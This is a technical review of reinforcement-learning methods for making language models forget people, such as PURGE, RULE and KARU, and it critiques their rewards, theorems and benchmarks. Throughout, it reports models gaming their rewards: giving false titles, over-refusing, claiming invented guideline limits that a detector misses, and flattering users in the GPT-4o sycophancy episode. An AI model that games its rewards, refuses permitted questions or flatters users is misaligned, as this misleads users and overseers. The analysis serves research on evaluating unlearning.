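The researchers first have the model answer the benchmark's questions about the person. GPT-4 then uses the answers to list up to 100 names, titles, places and other details distinctive of that person. For King, these could include his novels, film adaptations, co-authors and pseudonyms, but not generic words like "author". Finally, they check the list by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive entries.

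The reward is 1 if an answer contains none of the entries and 0 if it contains any. An entry with several words counts only if all of them appear, so "man" alone does not match the entry "rich man". During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question, the word search scores them, and GRPO compares each score with the rest of the group. The objective averages over an answer's tokens, so each token in a long answer that leaks contributes less to the update than each token in a short one. The update also includes a KL penalty.

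PURGE has no warm start and hardly needs one, because almost any wrong answer avoids the 50 names. In the run on King, Zaradoukas and colleagues plot average rewards between roughly 0.5 and 1, so clean answers were common from early on.

The researchers applied unlearning to Phi-3-Mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, separately for each person. The table shows the average overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, from 0 to 1. Lower scores are better for questions about the forgotten person, and higher scores are better for questions about related people and facts. The adversarial questions are designed to extract the knowledge indirectly, for example through role play or another language.

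| Treatment | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions | Related direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.538 |
| Prompt telling the model to forget | 0.502 | 0.514 | 0.484 | 0.586 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.467 | 0.488 | 0.584 | 0.539 |
| SFT on refusals | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.544 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.525 |

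PURGE reduced recall more than most of the alternatives and did little harm to related knowledge. NPO, which trains against recorded answers instead of fresh samples, forgot far more but also lost more of what it should have kept. On adversarial questions, PURGE did no better than a prompt telling the model to forget. The scores vary a lot, and PURGE's standard deviations, at around 0.2, are larger than any of its average gains. Gradient ascent may also be a weak comparison, since its learning rate was about a thirtieth of NPO's.

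In their abstract, Zaradoukas and colleagues report 11% unlearning effectiveness with 98% of the original utility preserved, but they never define either figure. The 11% has at least two possible readings. Recall fell by an average of 11 percentage points on direct and adversarial questions, and by 11% of its original value on fill-in-the-blank sentences. On utility, the model lost an average of about two points on three of the five tests and improved on the other two. Under either reading, the 11% measures a decline in how much of the correct answer the model reproduces, not the share of facts it has forgotten. On direct questions, the treated model still reproduced about four-fifths as much of the correct answers as before.

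The 5.5% gain in "fluency" is a gain in the variety of word pairs and triples, which isn't the same as better writing. The claim that PURGE uses up to 46 times fewer tokens is based on its forget set, which contains 13,245 tokens per person, against 298,067 for NPO and 615,585 for DPO, both of which train on recorded answers. But this count leaves out the answers that the model writes during training, which account for a large part of the computation in reinforcement learning.

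The sample answers show that the treated model learned to avoid the correct title by giving a false one, which nothing in the reward discourages. When asked for King's first novel, it named *The Sun Also Rises*, which is by Hemingway. When asked for the singer Marie Osmond's debut single, "Paper Roses", it answered "Paper Rosie". The second answer suggests that the model still knew the title, because a model that had lost it would be unlikely to come so close.

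### What PURGE's theorems prove

Zaradoukas and colleagues support PURGE with three theorems. All of them assume that the reward is 0 or 1 and that the clip threshold ε, the step size η and the KL coefficient β stay constant during training. Their result on suppression concerns the leakage $p_t$, the probability that the model's answer to one of the questions contains a forbidden entry after $t$ updates. For GRPO as they use it, they conclude that

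$$p_T\le(1-\eta\varepsilon)^T\,p_0$$

This is geometric decay because each update removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining leakage. If ηε is 0.01, at most 37% of the original leakage is left after 100 updates and at most 0.7% after 500.

The proof depends on every update lowering the probability of every forbidden answer by at least the fraction ηε. Zaradoukas and colleagues assert that the zero reward and the clip guarantee this, but they do not derive it, and neither the reward nor the clip guarantees it. The clip limits how far one batch can push a probability down but sets no minimum decrease. If all the answers in a group leak, their advantages are zero, so nothing lowers their probabilities, and the KL penalty may even raise them. Geometric decay is therefore better seen as an assumption about training than as a proven property of GRPO.

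A more general version of the theorem allows a small share α of the original policy to be mixed back in at each update. The researchers use it to explain why some leakage persists in practice. In the limit, it guarantees only that the treated model leaks no more than the original did. They count a rise in average reward as confirmation, but any training run that makes some progress would show such a rise.

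The theorem on utility is sound as mathematics. For any measure of quality between 0 and 1, the change in its average value satisfies

$$\Delta_u\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{original})}$$

This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much two distributions can differ when their KL divergence is small. The measured divergence of about 0.05 gives a bound of 0.158. Zaradoukas and colleagues call this a relative drop of at most about 16%, but the bound applies to the absolute drop. The untreated model scored 0.348 on the truthfulness test, so an absolute drop of 0.158 would be a relative drop of 45%.

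The value 0.05 is also probably the wrong one to use in the bound. The theorem requires the divergence over whole answers to questions where the model's behaviour should not change. The training run instead measures divergence on questions about the person to be forgotten, using a formula that compares one token at a time. If 0.05 is an average per token, a 20-token answer has a divergence of about 1 nat and the bound rises to 0.71, which rules out almost nothing. Training also resets the reference model at the start of each round, so the penalty does not keep the policy close to the original model used in the theorem.

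The third theorem compares PURGE's average loss over $T$ updates with the loss of an ideal model retrained without the forgotten data. Under the theorem, the gap ("regret") shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. The argument treats GRPO as an optimiser that moves freely through the space of probability distributions, where the problem is well behaved. But a real update changes shared weights, so lowering the probability of one answer can alter the probabilities of thousands of others. The theorem also needs a step size that shrinks over time, whereas the stated assumptions keep it constant. Even if the result held, it would not establish the kind of match with a retrained model that Yu and colleagues define, because two models can have the same average loss and answer individual questions differently.

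Zaradoukas and colleagues say they cannot test this theorem because they cannot retrain a language model from scratch. But their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, offer a partial test because they include a model fine-tuned without the data to be forgotten. TOFU's truth ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false statements about those authors. It was 0.475 for the model before unlearning and 0.627 for the model fine-tuned without the data. PURGE raised it to 0.484, about 6% of the way from the first value to the second, and NPO raised it to 0.538.

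The theorems do not cover what the weights contain, so a model could satisfy all three by learning never to mention the 50 entries while still storing everything about King. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether the knowledge is erased or only harder to retrieve.

### RULE: learning when to refuse

Zhang and colleagues presented RULE (Reinforcement UnLEarning) at NeurIPS in 2025. They argue that a model should clearly refuse questions about a forgotten subject, because garbled or invented answers annoy users and may reveal to an attacker that someone has tampered with the model. It is difficult to make a model refuse questions about Stephen King, for example, without also making it refuse questions about other novelists.

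Chat models rarely refuse harmless questions about a famous author, so RULE would start with few refusals to reward. To address this cold start, Zhang and colleagues begin with SFT on 300 questions per person, with answers such as "I'm not certain about Stephen King." For the reinforcement learning that follows, GPT-4o-mini rewrites questions about the person to be forgotten so that they concern someone else, for example turning a question about King into one about J.K. Rowling. The model should answer these boundary questions normally, even though they look almost the same as the forbidden ones.

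The reward has two branches, each with two parts worth half a point:

- For a question about the forgotten person, the answer earns 0.5 if it matches a list of refusal phrases and 0.5 if it names the person.
- For a boundary question, the answer earns 0.5 if it is not a refusal and 0.5 if it overlaps enough with what the original model would have written.

The first branch gives these rewards when the question is about King's first novel:

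| Answer | Refusal phrase | Names King | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not familiar with Stephen King." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "I'm not sure, but Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A hedged leak gets the same reward as a proper refusal, and a full disclosure gets the same reward as "I don't know". The low recall after training suggests that the model rarely exploited this, perhaps because the warm start had already trained it to refuse plainly.

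Zhang and colleagues ran the second stage separately with PPO, GRPO and Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that has no value model and compares rewards across a whole batch. They used Meta's Llama 3 8B and the RWKU benchmark. Recall is again the overlap with correct answers, now on a scale from 0 to 100. Naturalness combines an AI judge's scores for readability, helpfulness and truthfulness.

| Treatment | Recall of forgotten person | Adversarial questions only | Naturalness | Recall of related facts |
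|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 74.7 | 70.6 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 35.3 | 34.0 | 75.1 |
| Warm start only | 57.1 | 51.2 | 73.4 | 77.4 |
| RULE with PPO | 27.4 | 36.0 | 86.0 | 73.9 |
| RULE with GRPO | 27.7 | 38.3 | 89.1 | 73.7 |
| RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 | 35.0 | 81.6 | 64.2 |

PPO and GRPO performed almost equally well, so PPO's value model had no visible benefit here. RULE used about 12% of the forget set and boundary questions amounting to 8% of the retain set, whereas the NPO baseline used the whole forget set. For each person, the second stage took only 20 update steps, or about half an hour on four GPUs.

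The paper's title credits RULE with "Pareto optimality", which means that no competing method does better on forgetting without doing worse on retention, or the reverse. A Pareto-optimal method can still lose a considerable amount of knowledge that it should retain. The GRPO version lost 14 points on related facts, and the Reinforce++ version, which forgot the most, lost 23. This damage did not show up in general tests of reasoning and factual knowledge, where the GRPO version's scores rose slightly. The results for Llama 3.1 can't show how RULE compares with other methods on a second model, because the figures for the untreated model, the baselines and the warm start are identical to those for Llama 3 to the last decimal, which suggests that someone copied them over.

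The experiments confirm that the warm start matters. Without it, GRPO reduced recall of the forgotten person only from 76.9 to 71.4, while the full method reduced it to 27.7. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the warm start with a prompt that told the model to refuse. They included the prompt when the model generated rollouts and removed it for the updates. Recall of the forgotten person fell to 44.2, but recall of related facts also fell, to 65.5. They suspect that the model never learned when to refuse because the text it trained on didn't include the instruction.

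Boundary questions were just as important. Replacing them with questions about unrelated people lowered recall of the forgotten person to 19.9, the lowest figure in the comparison, but the model learned to refuse almost everything, and its recall of related facts fell sharply to 23.6.

*Replay What Matters*, a follow-up to RULE, points out that much of RULE's training is wasted. Easy questions soon stop providing a useful signal. Low-scoring answers to hard boundary questions are the informative ones, but RULE discards them after a single use. The paper proposes storing and reusing them.

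Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that RULE generalises better than refusal training alone. The proof compares upper limits on the two error rates, but a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error. It also assumes that a model with only refusal training might wrongly refuse every permitted question. In their experiment, the model with only refusal training (the warm start) scored 77.4 on related facts, better than any version of RULE.

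On MUSE, a benchmark in which a model has to forget the *Harry Potter* books, RULE used 2.9% of the forget set. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 58.4 to 0 on reproducing passages and from 63.9 to 0.9 on answering questions about the books, while its score on the material it was meant to retain stayed at about 55. Gradient ascent also brought both forgetting scores to zero but destroyed the abilities the model was meant to keep.

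These numbers are impressive for refusal, which RULE trains, but they provide little evidence about whether the model still has the knowledge. "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" shares almost no words with any correct answer about him, so a model that has learned to give this reply will score close to zero on recall even if it retains every fact. The naturalness score has a similar bias. The judge's instructions give full marks for helpfulness to a refusal that names the person, but only three out of five to a helpful answer that reveals something. In one example in the paper, the judge gave the lowest helpfulness mark to a direct answer that it rated fully truthful. This scoring probably explains why the untreated model got only 26.4 out of 100 for helpfulness. The judge also gave "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" full marks for truthfulness.

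The adversarial questions are more informative because they make it harder for the model to recognise when to refuse. On direct questions, RULE with GRPO had a recall of 16.8, compared with 39.0 for NPO. On adversarial questions, its recall was 38.3, compared with 35.3 for NPO, so its advantage vanished. One would expect this if the model had learned to recognise a type of question but retained the answers. Zhang and colleagues tried to train the knowledge back in with the original passages and report that the model resisted relearning, but continued refusals could produce the same result.

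## What the model learns when the reward is imperfect

RULE gives the full reward to the answer "I'm not familiar with Stephen King", while PURGE gives it zero if King's name is on the list of forbidden entries. Both rewards measure something that software can check in the text of an answer, rather than measuring forgetting directly, and training produces whatever raises the reward.

### Scoring the same answers five ways

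PURGE uses the simplest kind of reward, a list of forbidden words. A reward can also come from a classifier, which is a network trained to recognise one property of a text. Examples are Perspective API, which scored toxicity for Quark, and refusal detectors. It can also come from a judge, a large language model that grades answers according to written instructions, called a rubric.

Developers can also combine these. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, add a penalty for refusals to a word list:

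$$R=0.4\,F+0.6\,N F$$

Here $F$ is 1 if the answer contains no forbidden entry and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is not a refusal.

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget Stephen King, and a user asks for the title of his first novel. The table shows the scores four possible answers would get if the classifiers and the judge made no mistakes. The last four columns follow the rules Balbastre and colleagues used.

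| Answer | Toxicity classifier | Word list | Word list with refusal penalty | Refusal detector | Judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't answer that question." | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| "It's the one about a bullied girl who wrecks her school prom with her mind." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Horror writers often sell short stories to magazines before they publish a novel." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

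The toxicity classifier doesn't help because none of the answers is offensive. The word list rejects only the plain disclosure, so a model can satisfy it by refusing, hinting or talking about horror fiction in general. Which of these is best depends on the purpose. A company with a legal duty to withhold something may accept refusals. Balbastre and colleagues want the model to say something useful about the wider topic whenever it can without revealing facts about the person, and their rubric rewards this.

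The refusal penalty is weaker than it looks because GRPO scales rewards within each group. In a group of six disclosures and two refusals, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is 0.4 or 1. Training discourages refusals only when the model also gives answers that neither disclose nor refuse, often enough to raise the group's average reward above 0.4.

### One model family, four rewards

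Balbastre and colleagues tested the four rewards in the last columns of the table on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run trained a model to forget one of ten people from the RWKU benchmark, among them Bruce Lee, Karl Marx and Serena Williams. Half of the 320 runs started from the original model and half from a warm start on broad answers. The researchers kept the other GRPO settings the same, with groups of eight answers and a KL coefficient of 0.04.

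For the rubric reward, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered five yes-or-no questions about each response, and a fixed rule converted its answers into a score. A response that revealed facts about the person scored 0, one organised around the person scored 0.1, and a useful response about the broader topic scored 1. The refusal detector screened out refusals beforehand.

To find out what the models had learned, the researchers set aside a fifth of the questions for each person and gave 60 of them to each trained model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, checked every answer for six things:

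- a mention of the person's name or a variant of it
- facts about the person ("semantic leakage")
- help with the question asked
- useful information about the broader topic
- refusal or avoidance of the topic
- a drift into another language

One answer can have several of these labels. The table shows medians across the ten people for the smallest and largest models after a warm start, alongside the untreated models.

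| Reward | Size | Leaks facts | Useful on broader topic | Refuses or avoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.5B | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Word list | 0.5B | 2.5% | 5.8% | 98.3% |
| Word list with refusal penalty | 0.5B | 57.5% | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| Refusal detector | 0.5B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Rubric | 0.5B | 0.8% | 98.3% | 70.8% |
| Untreated | 7B | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Word list | 7B | 50.0% | 95.8% | 18.3% |
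| Word list with refusal penalty | 7B | 36.7% | 97.5% | 45.8% |
| Refusal detector | 7B | 6.7% | 9.2% | 95.0% |
| Rubric | 7B | 1.7% | 98.3% | 77.5% |

The word list had opposite effects on small and large models. The 0.5B and 1.5B models avoided almost every question, whereas the 7B model kept answering and revealed facts half the time. This is partly because refusals were easier to reinforce in the 0.5B model. After the warm start and before any reinforcement learning, it already refused or avoided 40% of the audit questions, while the 7B model refused or avoided none. But starting rates don't fully explain the results, since the 1.5B and 3B models started at similar rates, 10% and 8%, and ended at 99.2% and 73%.

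The leakage at 7B occurs partly because the reward checks for listed words rather than meaning. Balbastre and colleagues took their lists from PURGE and point out that the lists can miss aliases and paraphrases. Unfinished training may also contribute, since the model still named the person in 35% of its answers.

With the rubric, leakage stayed between 0.8% and 3.3% at every model size, and at least 98% of answers gave useful information about the broader topic. The high avoidance rate is less worrying because the audit counts a change of subject as avoidance, and the rubric rewards changing the subject. Still, someone who asks about Bruce Lee gets a short explanation of something else, and at the three smaller sizes, the answers helped with the actual question at most 2.5% of the time.

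The lectures aren't always reliable either. One answer to a question about the martial art that Lee created earned full marks, although it covered taekwondo and aerobics, listed *The Last Samurai* as a karate film and broke off in mid-sentence. None of the judge's five questions is about whether an answer is true. At all four sizes, the rubric-trained models scored lowest among the warm-started models on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test. The test is scored by counting overlapping words, so the models' longer answers may partly explain their low scores.

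### Gaming the refusal detector

Reward gaming was easiest to see where the detector made mistakes. When the researchers asked a 1.5B model trained with the refusal penalty how the Industrial Revolution had shaped Marx's views, it apologised and explained at length that its guidelines discouraged political topics. The detector missed this refusal, so the answer earned a high reward. Under this reward, the 0.5B and 1.5B models without a warm start refused or avoided every audit question in the median case.

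The opposite error occurred in a 7B model trained to refuse. When asked how Marlon Brando's acting technique had influenced film, it replied, "This method is transformative." The detector classified this as a refusal. A detector that is accurate on ordinary text can be unreliable as a reward, because training reinforces answers that earn reward through misclassification.

### A forget score that misses the difference

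RWKU's own forget score measures overlap with the correct answers, and it did not distinguish between these outcomes. The table shows the 3B models after a warm start.

| Reward | Change in forget score | Leaks facts in audit | Useful on broader topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.316 | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Word list with refusal penalty | −0.217 | 45.0% | 95.0% |
| Refusal detector | −0.261 | 0% | 6.7% |
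| Rubric | −0.218 | 1.7% | 98.3% |

The rubric and the word list with a refusal penalty lowered the forget score by almost the same amount, but one of the resulting models leaked facts in 1.7% of its audit answers and the other in 45%. At 7B, the forget score partly reversed the audit's ranking of the rewards. The word list lowered the score by 0.164 and the refusal reward by only 0.036, yet the model trained with the word list leaked far more in the audit.

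The benchmark and the audit may both be right, because they use different prompts. RWKU also includes fill-in-the-blank sentences and adversarial prompts, whereas Balbastre and colleagues trained and audited on ordinary questions. A model may refuse a question about Brando and still complete a sentence about him. But the published comparisons of PURGE and RULE rely largely on the benchmark score, and a lower score doesn't show whether a model has learned to refuse, change the subject or rephrase.

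### Cold starts and other limits

Cold starts were a serious problem for the larger models. Balbastre and colleagues stopped a run early if, on average, no more than 5% of its groups contained any difference in reward. Of the 80 cold-start runs at 3B and 7B, they report only one that passed this test, a 3B model under the rubric reward, and it still leaked facts in 98.3% of its audit answers. The larger models answered correctly so consistently that there were few other answers to reinforce. Increasing the group size to 16 or 32 answers did not help in pilot runs with the word list.

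The researchers solved this problem with a warm start, training the model on broad answers until more than 10% of sampled answers earned full marks from the rubric. At a 10% rate, a group of eight contains at least one such answer 57% of the time. After the warm start, the 7B model still leaked facts in 97.5% of its audit answers. Training with the rubric reward then cut this to 1.7%.

The warm start also gave the rubric an advantage, because it taught the kind of answer that the rubric rewards. Balbastre and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that the rubric is better from a neutral starting point. They ran each condition once per person, on one model family, and didn't test whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

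The audit may also understate leakage because it checks only the model's most probable answer to each question, while chatbots usually sample their answers. Sampling can give quite different results. The warm-started 7B model leaked almost every time in the audit, even though more than one in ten of its sampled answers during the warm start were good enough for full marks. Conversely, a treated model's most probable answers could be free of leaks while a sizeable minority of its sampled answers leak.

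### Partial credit for fewer leaks

PURGE's binary reward provides no signal when every answer in a group leaks. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests two graded alternatives on Phi-3-Mini, with 20 people to forget and 1,500 training steps. The exponential reward is

$$R=e^{-m/\tau}$$

where $m$ is the number of forbidden matches in the answer and τ sets how fast the reward falls. With τ = 0.5, one match leaves a reward of 0.14 and two leave 0.02. The model can therefore learn that one leak is better than two before it has produced a single clean answer.

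The PageRank reward, named after Google's method of ranking web pages, also depends on which entries appear. It links entries with similar meanings in a network, weights each by how closely it is connected to the person, and subtracts the weights of the entries in an answer from 1. An answer with two peripheral details weighted 0.1 each gets a reward of 0.8, while one with two central details weighted 0.9 each gets 0. Plain PageRank puts most of the weight on a few entries, so the researchers also tried a "softmax" version that spreads it more evenly.

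| Reward | Fill in the blank | Direct questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.657 | 0.539 | 0.629 |
| Binary (PURGE) | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank, softmax version | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

Lower scores mean better forgetting. *Beyond Binary Rewards* claims that both graded rewards outperform the binary one, but the exponential reward scored slightly worse than the binary reward on all three tests. The softmax version scored about 0.02 better, a small difference compared with standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.19 across people. The researchers also chose the softmax version using the same benchmark, on which plain PageRank did no better on average than the binary reward.

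The evidence for faster learning is better. After 100 steps, the softmax version had reduced the forget score by 25.2%, compared with 13.3% for the binary reward. It needed 500 steps to reach the level that the binary reward reached after 1,500.

The benefit of graded rewards should come early in training, because every clean answer earns 1 under all of these rewards. Late in training, most groups contain only clean answers, and in those groups a graded reward provides no more signal than a binary one. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by contrast, argues on theoretical grounds that graded rewards maintain a useful signal throughout training.

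The reward may also matter less than other details of the experiment. The binary reward lowered fill-in-the-blank recall by 0.285 in this study but by 0.055 on the same model in the original PURGE paper, although the researchers say they used PURGE's default settings. Partial credit also doesn't address paraphrases, because the graded rewards still depend on matching words.

### Rewards for individual words

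To avoid blaming "first novel was" as much as "*Carrie*", Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, score tokens separately. They start from the ideal of a model retrained without the forgotten data and ask which reward would move the current model towards it. For a token $v$ in a given context, the answer is

$$r^*(v)=-\ln\frac{p_{\text{current}}(v)}{p_{\text{retrained}}(v)}$$

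If the current model gives "*Carrie*" a probability of 0.8 and the retrained model would give it 0.01, the reward is −4.4. Since nobody has the retrained model, Xu and colleagues keep only the sign. When the question is about the forgotten person, tokens that state facts about them get −1, tokens from standard refusals get +1, and all other tokens get 0. When the question is about something the model should remember, they reverse the signs. A program that recognises names finds the facts in advance. On RWKU, these facts make up less than 10% of the original model's tokens.

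Rewarding refusals doesn't really follow from the ideal of a model that had never read about King, because such a model might guess a title instead of refusing. This reward reflects the goal of earlier unlearning methods. As written, the rule also rewards each refusal token, so a long refusal can receive a higher total reward than a short one.

Xu and colleagues added token rewards to RULE on Llama 3 8B. Their full system, KARU, also trains the model to be less certain where a forgotten fact would appear, and trains it more on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. The table shows the effect of the token rewards separately.

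| Method | Recall of forgotten person | Adversarial questions only | Recall of related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| RULE with PPO | 30.3 | 34.2 | 61.4 |
| With token rewards | 27.7 | 39.0 | 63.9 |
| Full KARU with PPO | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| RULE with GRPO | 32.5 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| With token rewards | 25.6 | 36.2 | 70.4 |
| Full KARU with GRPO | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

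Token rewards helped more with GRPO than with PPO, which already has a value model to divide credit among tokens. With PPO, recall on adversarial questions even rose. The gains also depend on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues reported that RULE had a recall of 27.4 with PPO and 27.7 with GRPO, lower than Xu and colleagues measured for the same method. Compared with those figures, token rewards alone bring no gain with PPO and about two points with GRPO. The full system still does better, but on adversarial questions it roughly matches NPO, which scored 33.0.

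Even when the reward scores only the whole answer, training targets the relevant words fairly well. Xu and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the predictions of a RULE-trained model and those of the original. It was 0.770 where a fact about King was about to appear and 0.246 elsewhere. Most of the difference was in the first token of a name, and predictions for the rest of the name hardly changed, so a model trained this way may avoid starting an answer that it could still finish.

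### Correcting the reward model

For qualities such as helpfulness, no word list exists, and developers often train a reward model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, it predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. If some comparisons are mislabelled or misleading, the reward model learns the mistake and reinforcement learning passes it on to the policy.

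*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing a bad answer back to these comparisons. The reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers. Subtracting the rejected answer's numbers from the preferred answer's gives a direction that the reward model has learned to favour. The method collects the comparisons closest to the bad answer until a weighted average of their directions reproduces that answer's representation, or comes as close as the data allow. It then reverses the reward model's training on these comparisons and fine-tunes the policy on the prompts that had produced bad answers, with a KL penalty on those that had produced good ones.

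Liu and colleagues tested this on dialogue and summarisation with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using 500 extra prompts per task to look for bad answers. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of the SFT model it started from. For models trained with PPO or a related algorithm, this share was 67% to 71% before the treatment, which raised it by 4 to 13 percentage points.

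They take the improvement as evidence that the method identified the comparisons responsible, but extra training on the failed prompts might have helped regardless of which comparisons they unlearned. Unlearning the same number of comparisons at random would be a useful control. The method also assumes that a bad answer must have had a high reward, although a policy can produce low-reward answers because training has not eliminated them.

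### A sycophancy score at OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, may together have caused the flattery.

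OpenAI trained GPT-5, released that August, specifically to be less sycophantic. According to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a review that quotes the model's system card (OpenAI's safety report), the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use and used the score as a reward in training. It chose training over a written instruction to the model because such instructions have less influence on what a model writes. The system card lists less sycophancy among the model's significant advances.

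This is reward-based unlearning of a behaviour in a widely used product, and the lessons from the refusal detector apply here. A falling sycophancy score is weak evidence of less sycophancy if the same scorer provided the reward, because the model may have learned to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects. A separate judge and new conversations, like those in the audit by Balbastre and colleagues, would make a better test. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, penalising that reasoning can hide a behaviour instead of ending it, which is a good reason to keep the reasoning away from automated graders.

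## What the KL penalty preserves and what it costs

The KL penalty limits reward gaming, but it also preserves some of the behaviour that training should remove. How much it preserves depends on its weight β, the direction of the divergence and the reference model.

### The best policy under the penalty

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring outputs. If one sentence scores highest, that policy writes it every time, even if the reward captures human wishes perfectly.

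With the penalty, the objective for a single prompt is

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p$ is the policy, $p_0$ the reference model and $r(y)$ the reward of output $y$. Writing $r(y)$ as $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$ merges the two sums:

$$J(p)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ makes the probabilities in $p^*$ add up to 1 and does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so the best policy is $p^*$. Training multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Korbak and colleagues prove this for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same argument for any β. The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

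Suppose a model gives an unwanted output 20% of the time, and the reward is 0 for that output and 1 for everything else.

| Policy | Unwanted output | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Optimum with β = 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.22 | 1.78 |
| Complete removal | 0% | 0.22 | infinite |

The unwanted output never disappears, because multiplying a positive probability by a positive number can't give zero. But the penalty does little to preserve it. With β = 0.1, the objective is only about a millionth higher at the optimum than with complete removal.

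For a strict requirement, such as never cursing, Korbak and colleagues suggest a different target distribution, which sets the probability of every text with a curse to zero and rescales the rest. Sampling from the original model and discarding every reply that contains a curse gives the same distribution. (The paper's definition swaps the cases for texts with and without curses.)

This filtered model is the closest one to the original that never misbehaves. If the original misbehaves with probability $u$, the distance is −ln(1 − u), which is 0.22 nats for 20% and 4.6 nats for 99%. For any policy that has completely stopped misbehaving, the divergence splits into two parts:

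$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference})=-\ln(1-u)+\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{filtered reference})$$

The second part measures how much the policy has changed among the acceptable outputs. If a developer removes a behaviour that occurred 20% of the time and measures a divergence of 3 nats, about 2.8 nats came from changes that were not needed to remove the behaviour.

### Which distribution comes first

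Quark's penalty has the reference first, and in this direction complete removal has an infinite cost. With the same rewards as before, the best policy is

$$p(y)=\frac{\beta\,p_0(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The unwanted output now falls from 20% to 7.0% with β = 0.5 and to 1.8% with β = 0.1, compared with 3.3% and 0.001% when the policy comes first. As β shrinks, the remaining probability shrinks roughly in proportion instead of exponentially.

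Quark does not maximise reward directly, so its optimum is different again. When outputs are a single token long, the policy that best satisfies Quark's objective after the top reward token is a mixture:

$$p(y\mid r_K)=\frac{D_K(y)+\beta\,p_0(y)}{1+\beta}$$

Here $D_K(y)$ is the share of output $y$ in the top quantile. Lu and colleagues used β = 0.05 for toxicity, which gives the original model a weight of 4.8%. A token that the original model produced 20% of the time would still have a probability of about 1%, even if it never appeared in the top quantile. The calculation is more complicated for longer texts, but the penalty pulls each next-token prediction towards the original in the same way.

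### Estimating the divergence

A developer can calculate the divergence for each next token exactly, by summing over the whole vocabulary, or estimate it from the token that the model sampled. Quark uses the exact sum. Zaradoukas and colleagues use a common estimate in PURGE:

$$\hat{k}=\frac{q}{p}-\ln\frac{q}{p}-1$$

where $q$ is the reference model's probability for the sampled token and $p$ is the policy's. The estimate is never negative, and its average over many samples is KL(policy‖reference).

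The average depends heavily on rare outputs. In the example with β = 0.5, treating each answer as one token, an acceptable answer contributes 0.017 and an unwanted one 3.30. Unwanted answers make up 3.3% of the total but account for 87% of the measured divergence. A batch without any of them would give an estimate of 0.017 nats, when the true value is 0.124. This error becomes more likely as unlearning succeeds, so a low reading late in training is weak evidence that the model has barely moved.

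There is also a problem with the gradient. PURGE includes the estimate in the quantity it optimises, as GRPO normally does. If the software differentiates it with the sampled tokens held fixed, the gradient is

$$\nabla\hat{k}=\Big(1-\frac{q}{p}\Big)\nabla\ln p$$

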